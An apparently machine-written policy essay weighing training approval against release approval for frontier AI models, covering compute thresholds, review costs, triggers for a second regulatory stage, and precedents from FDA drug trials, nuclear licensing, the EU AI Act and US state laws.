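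*Certified Safe* recognizes that the regulator faces competing pressures. It cites a projection that a model with the abilities implied by 10^26 operations, which cost more than $150 million in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028. Salvador suggests tiers ranging from a duty to report to full certification, and would let the regulator change the threshold. But even a relative threshold could miss a leading model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an article on why OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training computation than the earlier GPT-4.5.

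### What counts as one training run

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to say when training ends. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that Executive Order 14110 did not say whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold. The EU's AI Act counts the main run, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Salvador also counts fine-tuning, but a developer may not know at the outset how much reinforcement learning it will do, because it can continue for as long as the model keeps improving.

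Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the main threshold rules do not address this computation. By his account, an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers, which would put that model far below Salvador's threshold. Long answers are also becoming cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of test performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year.

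A training forecast for a covered model would have to state how much computation the model may use for each answer. Otherwise the developer could follow its training plan exactly and still end up with a much more capable system than officials expected.

A training approval law would have to define when an updated model counts as a new one. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes a European test for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company generally takes on a developer's duties if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the law borrowed that test for developers' own updates, a company could make four updates of 30% each, more than doubling the total computation, without applying again. To prevent this, the law would need to apply the threshold to the combined computation of successive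 updates.

### Four Gemini models in seven weeks

Salvador assumed in 2024 that frontier developers released a new generation every one to two years. In the autumn of 2026, Google DeepMind released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, which the programmer Simon Willison lists as Hydrogen, Argon, Carbon and Neon. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes Neon, released on November 18, as a small improvement on Carbon at about 17% lower cost per task.

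The assumption may still be roughly right for large training runs. In the summer, Lundy reported in *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* that Gemini 4 was in its main training run, which suggests that the four models share much of their training. Google has built on earlier models before. According to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, Gemini 3.5 Flash is "based on" Gemini 3 Flash, which is based on Gemini 3 Pro. If one main run produced all the Gemini 4 models, a regulator would have made one decision about training and four about release.

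The number of applications open at once equals the rate of new applications times the length of each review. If Google submitted four models every seven weeks, the regulator would have two or three of its applications open at a time with a 30-day review, and 27 with an 11-month review, the median for new drugs in 2022. Google may not keep up that pace, but even the slower one described in Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) would lead to about 13 open applications with an 11-month review.

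So the change since 2024 is mainly an argument against release approval. A regulator could reduce the number of reviews by approving a family of models together and reviewing only material changes. Training approval would also require many reviews if the law treated each later round of reinforcement learning as a new run.

### What each approval would cost

The FDA cut its median review time by about two thirds between 1980 and 2022 while approving more drugs. This is an encouraging sign that regulators get faster with experience, but the improvement took four decades. The FDA is also a poor comparison because a patent protects a drug company's profits for years, while an AI developer's lead may last only months. Free models are four to seven months behind, so even a three-month review could use up half of a developer's lead.

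Testing would take up much of the review time. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that large studies of whether a model helps people do harm can take months to plan, run and analyze, while frontier models advance from week to week. It proposes using studies of older models, together with ordinary test scores, to estimate the results for newer ones. That would save time at release, but only if the link between scores and harm stayed the same for newer models.

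The FDA's review of clinical trial plans, which *Certified Safe* says takes up to 30 days, is a closer precedent for training approval. If a four-month run costs $1 billion, mostly for chips, leaving those chips idle for a month would waste up to $250 million. That is more than the whole cost of approval in the earlier break-even example. A developer could avoid most of the waste by applying early or using the chips for other work while it waits.

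Staff are a constraint for both release and training approvals. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other experts, who work from thousands of settled requirements. An AI regulator would have far fewer applicants but would have to invent many of its tests. The UK's AI Security Institute needed five months to build a single test, Zero Energy.

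The $15 million budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would pay for 60 employees at an assumed $250,000 each per year, with nothing left for computing. The $100 million that Sexton recommends would pay for 400, less than a third of the FAA's number. Salvador suggests charging developers fees, which supply slightly more than half of the FDA's budget for medical product safety. Money alone may not be enough, since only about 5% of people with AI doctorates worked in government when Salvador wrote.

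Preparing a forecast should be fairly cheap. If a developer needs test runs with a hundredth of the final computation, each run would cost about $10 million for a $1 billion model, and developers already do many such runs for their own planning. Complying with release approval would cost more, because the developer has to run a full set of experiments, sometimes with human subjects, and repeat many of them when the model changes.

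Release review and training review would both favor large firms. A $20 million application adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion model and 20% to the cost of a $100 million one. *Certified Safe* cites research suggesting that firms with many products tend to get approved faster and are asked for less evidence. Salvador considers this manageable with subsidies and extra help for newcomers, since few small firms can afford to train a frontier model. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works better in an industry with few firms, in which case a regulator would have little reason to want more of them.

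Newcomers are probably at a greater disadvantage in a review before training than in one at release. At release, a new company can support its case with test results from its model. Before training, much of the evidence for a forecast comes from the company's earlier models, and a newcomer has none.

| Cost | Release approval | Training approval |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Lost sales and a shorter lead | Delayed research and possibly idle chips |
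| Staff | Many reviews, with tests to design and repeat | Fewer reviews, but monitoring throughout each run |
| Compliance | Full experiments, repeated after major changes | Forecasts, site preparation and checkpoint tests |
| Advantage to large firms | Fixed costs and experience with the regulator | The same, plus a record of earlier forecasts |

### What officials could require now

A regulator could already refuse to let a run start until the developer had declared the run's computation, prepared a suitable site, scheduled its tests and shown that it could stop the run. The developer could fix whatever caused a refusal. The regulator could also require forecasts and use them to set the level of security. A forecast that was 10 points too high would make the developer add some unnecessary protection, which is much less harmful than banning a safe model.

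Officials do not yet have a sound basis for refusing a training run because of what the finished model might be able to do, unless the forecast far exceeds an agreed limit. They have even less basis for refusing a run because of how the model might behave.

Approving a run in stages would reduce the problem. Officials could authorize the first third, examine the checkpoint, and then authorize the rest. They would then have to forecast across only a threefold increase in computation, well within the range where the better studies have small errors. The forecast could also use the model's own earlier scores. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) extrapolates from a model's past results in this way and reports an average error of 1.99% across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for a standard method. Training could continue during the review unless a score fell outside its expected range, so the chips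 would not sit idle.

This would work best for the main run, which most of the forecasting research covers. For reinforcement learning, Ho notes that developers have published too little about how much computation they use for anyone to establish even a basic trend. A regulator that required developers to report those amounts confidentially could start collecting the data with the next model.

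## Whether the second stage would arrive in time

Training approval protects only the models that developers start training after the approval rule takes effect. Under a phased law, someone therefore has to decide to begin the second stage well before those runs start. Officials need time to write detailed rules and hire people to apply them, and developers need time to secure their sites. The second stage arrives in time only if

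date of the decision + time to write the rules + time for hiring and security work ≤ start of the first run that needs approval

If hiring and security work happen at the same time, only the longer of the two counts.

In a hypothetical example, a government waits until training approval is justified before deciding, in January 2028, to require it. Rulemaking takes 12 months, and security work takes another 12 while the agency hires staff, so the first run under the new rule can't start until January 2030, two years late. A developer that begins a large run every six months would start four without approval in the meantime. If the value of models doubled every nine months, as investment in training was doing when Salvador wrote, models would be more than six times as valuable by the end of the wait (2^(24/9) = 6.3).

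Starting the second stage too early costs less than starting it too late. In the earlier break-even example, approval costs $200 million a run. Its benefit is about $51 million for a model half as valuable as the break-even model and about $775 million for one twice as valuable. If value doubles every nine months, starting nine months early loses a net amount of about $149 million on a run, while starting nine months late gives up a net benefit of about $575 million.

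A legislature can shorten the wait by having officials and developers do some of the work during the first stage. How much this matters depends on how fast models improve. Suppose officials want approval in force for any model that can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 100 hours. Suppose also that training takes four months and that the length of tasks models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI, the UK's testing institute, estimated in February. The table shows how capable the best existing model can be when officials make their decision without approval arriving too late.

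| Work finished before the decision | Wait after the decision | Tasks the best model can complete at the decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 1.6 hours |
| Rules written | 12 months | 9.4 hours |
| Rules written and sites secured | 1 month | 48 hours |

With no preparation, officials would have to act when models could do less than a sixtieth of what worried them, and few legislatures would find that a persuasive reason to act. With full preparation, officials could wait until models could do about half of what worried them.

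But full preparation means paying for the security work from the start, so phasing would postpone only the wait for permission. That could still be worthwhile, since waiting can leave expensive chips idle.

### What could bring in the second stage

A law could start training approval on a fixed date, or it could tie the start to a test of what models can do, a finding by intelligence agencies that attackers are interested in the models, or the regulator's judgment.

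| Trigger | How early it comes | How someone could game or block it | What happens if a theft goes undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Whenever the legislature chose, which may be too late | Lobby for a postponement | The second stage still starts |
| Capability test | When a model passes, which may be after it is worth stealing | Keep the best model away from the testers | The second stage still starts if a model passes |
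| Intelligence finding | When agencies see enough evidence of a threat | Delay or suppress the finding | It may never start if the law requires proof of theft |
| Agency's discretion | When the agency is willing to act | Lobby the agency, sue it or cut its budget | It depends on what other evidence the agency accepts |

With a fixed date, developers know when their sites must be ready, and the agency knows when it needs its staff. But to choose the date, the legislature has to guess how fast AI will improve. Legislators who chose January 2029 at the start of 2026 would not have known that, by the end of the year, a model would break into AISI's hardest test network for $168.

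A capability test responds to progress, but a model has to be trained before it can be tested, so the model that sets off the trigger will already have gone through training without approval. There may also be little warning. OpenAI's models went in one step from never breaking into AISI's hardest network to always succeeding, so a trigger based on that test would have come too late for GPT-6 Astra. An easier test would give more warning but also more false alarms.

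Developers could also manipulate the result. A developer that wanted to delay training approval could withhold its strongest model or make little effort to bring out the model's abilities. One that had already secured its sites might welcome an early trigger, because its rivals would have more work to do. Officials could reduce both problems by testing every covered model themselves.

An intelligence finding is the closest of the four to Salvador's idea, which concerns how likely thieves are to target models. Agencies may learn of a foreign government's plans before it acts. But the law would have to require evidence of interest in stealing models, not of a completed theft, because agencies could miss the earliest thefts. If they detect one theft in ten, the first they detect will be, on average, the tenth, and even if they detect half, it will be the second.

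The evidence for a finding would probably be secret, and an agency might not want to reveal how it got the information. A law could require agencies to give a yes-or-no statement once a year and show the evidence to only a few members of Congress. But the president supervises the agencies, and a president who opposed regulation could discourage them from saying yes.

An agency with discretion could weigh all of this evidence along with failed attacks and inspectors' reports. But it would have to take the blame for imposing a costly rule on a powerful industry before anything had gone wrong. It would need clear authority from Congress, and it might not use that authority even if Congress granted it.

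The safest design is probably a fixed date that a capability test or an intelligence finding can bring forward. If a developer hid its model's abilities or a theft went undetected, the second stage would still start on the fixed date. Congress could still change the date, but it would have to do so openly, by voting.

### Rushed runs and models already trained

If developers know when approval will begin, some may start runs early to avoid it. Starting early costs more because training methods keep improving. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, which is within the range of published estimates, a developer that starts two months early pays about 20% more for the same model. On a $1 billion run, that is $200 million, the same as the cost of approval in the earlier example. A developer could therefore gain only by moving a run forward by less than two months.

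That would affect only runs planned for the first two months of the second stage. But if approval cost $1 billion, a developer could gain by starting as much as seven and a half months early. The rushed runs might also take place at sites where the security work was unfinished, and so produce the poorly protected models that the rule was supposed to prevent.

A developer could also start a run just before the deadline and then continue it for a year with reinforcement learning. Lawmakers could prevent this by applying the rule to all training after the deadline, even if the run began earlier. They might give runs already in progress 90 days to meet the security standard and get permission to continue.

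Requiring permission to train cannot protect models that already exist, so they need a different rule. Part of the theft risk fades with time, because open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking skill. A model trained just before the deadline will usually offer a thief much less after a year. During that year, though, it may be among the most valuable models in the world, and a duty to secure existing weights would cover it.

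American drug law provides a precedent for dealing with products that are older than a rule. When the U.S. Congress (1962) tightened the rules, it exempted certain drugs that were already on sale and had not counted as new drugs under the old law. The exemption applied only while the drugs kept the same labeled uses. An AI law could similarly exempt an old model from training approval until its developer trained it further.

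The other precedent is a retrospective review. In 1962 Congress also required the FDA to re-examine every drug it had approved since 1938, this time for effectiveness. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a history on the agency's website, reports that the FDA did not hire the National Research Council to do the work until 1966. Thirty panels of experts then rated the drugs, and courts blocked the FDA's first attempts to remove ineffective ones. At the end of 1971 the agency was still dealing with companies' requests for hearings. A similar review of AI models would outlast their usefulness, so a regulator would do better to make developers secure the weights of old models than to judge how they trained those models.

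### How drug law gained an earlier checkpoint

Drug regulation is the closest precedent for starting with review before sale and later adding a checkpoint earlier in development. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which introduced safety review before sale, became law on June 25, 1938. Junod explains that it did not require approval in the full sense, because a company could start selling if the FDA did not respond within 60 days, which the agency could extend to 180.

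The law also gave the FDA some power over an earlier stage of development, by letting it make rules for drugs still under investigation. According to Junod, the agency did not use this authority to regulate trials until 1961, 23 years after the law passed.

By the late 1950s, there was plenty of evidence that drug trials were poor. Senator Estes Kefauver began holding hearings on the drug industry in 1958. Louis Lasagna, a clinical pharmacology expert, testified that it was shocking that patients could receive experimental drugs without any FDA regulation. The FDA's chief counsel later recalled that, to test a drug, a company's doctor would hand out samples to local physicians, who would write back that a few patients had taken it and "got along fine".

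Thalidomide then showed that a regulator could make the right decision about sale and still not prevent harm from what a company did beforehand. Frances Kelsey refused to approve the drug, which kept it off the American market, but its sponsor had already sent samples to thousands of doctors. They gave it to patients without telling them it was experimental, and Junod reports that this probably led to more than a dozen affected births in the United States.

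After that, the law changed quickly. Kelsey recalled that five or six years of fighting over new drug laws "suddenly melted away". The Drug Amendments of 1962 became law on October 10 of that year. They required proof that a drug was effective. They also required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a drug, whereas previously a company could start selling if the agency had not responded.

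The FDA issued new rules for drug trials in 1963. Before testing a drug in people, a company had to file a notice with its animal study results, a description of how the drug was made and a plan for the trial. Legally, the company was claiming an exemption from the federal ban on shipping unapproved drugs. Under a later edition of the FDA's regulations, a drug with a valid notice is exempt from that ban for the purpose of trials.

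The FDA's check before a drug trial is also lighter than its check before sale. FDA's *Proposed New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1983) describes a 30-day wait between filing the notice and starting the trial, and reports that research could go ahead within that time in 90% of cases. The final version, FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1987), kept the 30 days. The FDA could stop a trial with an order called a clinical hold, but if it did nothing, the company could begin. Companies had needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a new drug since 1962.

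The FDA also proposed to review the first trials of a new drug only for the safety of participants, and to leave most questions about scientific design until later. One reason was that only 20% of the new compounds that entered trials ever reached an application for sale. In the final rule, the agency accepted that this might let through some poorly designed early trials, because it did not want to impede innovation. An AI regulator could similarly review security and containment before a training run, and leave most questions about the model until it exists.

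However, reviewing at an earlier stage can mean reviewing many more cases. In a report for a Senate committee, *Competitive Problems in the Drug Industry*, Lemke (1979) counted 1,816 active applications for trials in May 1979. The FDA had approved 86 new drugs for sale in all of 1978. In AI, training review could instead involve fewer cases than release review, because one training run can lead to several released models.

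The comparison with drug regulation has another weakness. A trial gives people an existing drug before it goes on sale, which is closer to a developer using a finished model in-house than to training one. The FDA does not require permission to create a molecule. It was also able to extend its rules to trials fairly easily, because companies had to ship the drugs to doctors and the law already restricted shipping. Training a model involves no shipping, so a law on releasing models would not give an AI regulator a similar way to extend its rules to training.

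The FDA's history gives little reason to expect a regulator to add the earlier checkpoint in time on its own. The agency had authority and years of warning but acted only around the time of a disaster, though it then moved quickly. Its later overhaul of the same rules, with no emergency, took more than seven years. It published its first papers in October 1979, proposed rules on June 9, 1983, and issued the final version on March 19, 1987.

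The last of those steps alone took 45 months. If an AI regulator needed that long instead of the 12 months in the earlier example, the whole wait would be 57 months. With value doubling every nine months, models would be about 80 times as valuable by then. This comparison is pessimistic because the overhaul covered far more than one new checkpoint, but it shows why a phased law should require the training rules to be written before the trigger.

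### Two permissions for nuclear plants

By contrast, Congress required two approvals for nuclear power from the start, when there was very little experience with commercial reactors. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company needed a construction permit to build a reactor and then an operating license to run it.

The Atomic Energy Commission could grant a construction permit for a reactor before it had answered every safety question, because it would review safety again before the reactor ran. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1961, in a case about a reactor near Detroit. Justice William Douglas dissented, fearing that once a company had spent millions on a plant, the pressure to let it operate would be hard to resist.

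Companies came to see the second review as the greater problem because it put their investment at risk. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never entered commercial operation, largely because of a dispute over emergency evacuation plans. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission created a combined license, which lets a company settle most questions before construction. Congress endorsed the idea in 1992, and the commission granted the first such licenses in 2012, for two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The commission must still find that a plant meets the agreed criteria before the company can load fuel.

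Regulation of nuclear plants therefore moved toward earlier decisions, partly under pressure from the industry. Frontier AI developers might also prefer an early answer if they trusted it. But a company can specify a reactor in detail before building it, and inspectors can then check that the company built what it specified. Nobody can yet specify a model's behavior that way, so an AI regulator could not safely move most of its release review to before training.

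The nuclear precedent also weakens the argument that a new regulator must begin with one permission and learn from it before adding another. The Atomic Energy Commission handled two permissions from the beginning by requiring less certainty for the first. This does not show that the process was cheap, or that the Commission always caught what it should have at the first review.

### The European Union's moving deadline

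The EU's AI Act is the largest test so far of phasing in AI law. It came into force on August 1, 2024. Its bans on certain uses of AI applied from February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models from August 2025. Rules for high-risk systems, such as those that assess job or loan applications, were due to apply from August 2, 2026.

They did not arrive on time. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 (Euronews, 2025). The EU's legislators reached a provisional deal in May 2026, and the change took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*.

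Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months. High-risk systems built into certain products covered by EU product-safety law have until August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The official reason was that the preparation was unfinished, despite the two years between the law's entry into force and the deadline. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* and Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* both report that legislators wanted the necessary standards and support measures in place before the rules applied. Otherwise, companies would have had to meet requirements without an agreed way to show that they had done so.

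An American regulator would have the same difficulty if the date for training approval arrived before the regulator had decided how secure a site must be. A legislature could make a delay less likely by requiring officials to publish the standards a year or more in advance, or by naming an existing standard that applies if they don't.

Legislators delayed one stage of the law without repealing it, and they strengthened others. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator, says that the law keeps its basic approach and that the main changes concern deadlines, supervisors' powers and legal clarity. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same package added new banned practices and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

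Even a temporary delay can do harm. For eight months, companies did not know which deadline would apply, and those that had prepared early had spent money sooner than they needed to. If AI developers expected the date for training approval to slip, they would have less reason to begin expensive security work. The site upgrades might then be late, which would become an argument for another postponement.

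Europe introduced a light duty connected with training before a heavier one connected with sale. Since August 2025, developers have had to notify the Commission about large training runs, though they do not need its permission. The assessments required before high-risk systems go on the market were delayed. This order supports requiring notice of training runs in the first stage of a phased law, even if permission comes later.

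European legislators also gave general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, extra time to comply, until August 2, 2027. That delay may suit duties such as documentation, but it would be a poor choice for security, because an old model would be exempt for the whole period when it was most worth stealing.

### The state laws

No American state requires approval for training or release, but some state laws show how legislatures phase in lighter duties. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *Trust but Verify* treats California's law as the model for the other two. It also describes the problem behind all three, which is that governments may get stuck with rules that do not work if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

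California has chosen to collect evidence first, but its law does not automatically impose new duties after a worrying report. Lawmakers would have to pass another law to do that, as Congress did in 1962.

Legislators can also drop or weaken a requirement before it takes effect, as happened with both of these laws. SB 53 included audits by outside experts until September 2025, when legislators removed them shortly before passing the bill. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the limit fell to $1 million after negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul.

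Illinois has gone further by putting a second stage in the statute. Developers must publish frameworks and report incidents from 2027, and annual independent audits begin in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the audit mandate as the first state requirement of its kind. Because the date is already law, the audits can begin without another vote, and to stop them opponents would have to change the statute or persuade Congress to override it.

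Audits are easier to phase in than training approval because a developer can keep working during an audit. The Illinois schedule still depends on auditors having access to developers' systems, staff who understand frontier models, and a clear idea of what they are checking. If too few auditors are ready by 2028, Illinois will face the same choice as the EU, between enforcing a duty that developers cannot properly meet and postponing it.
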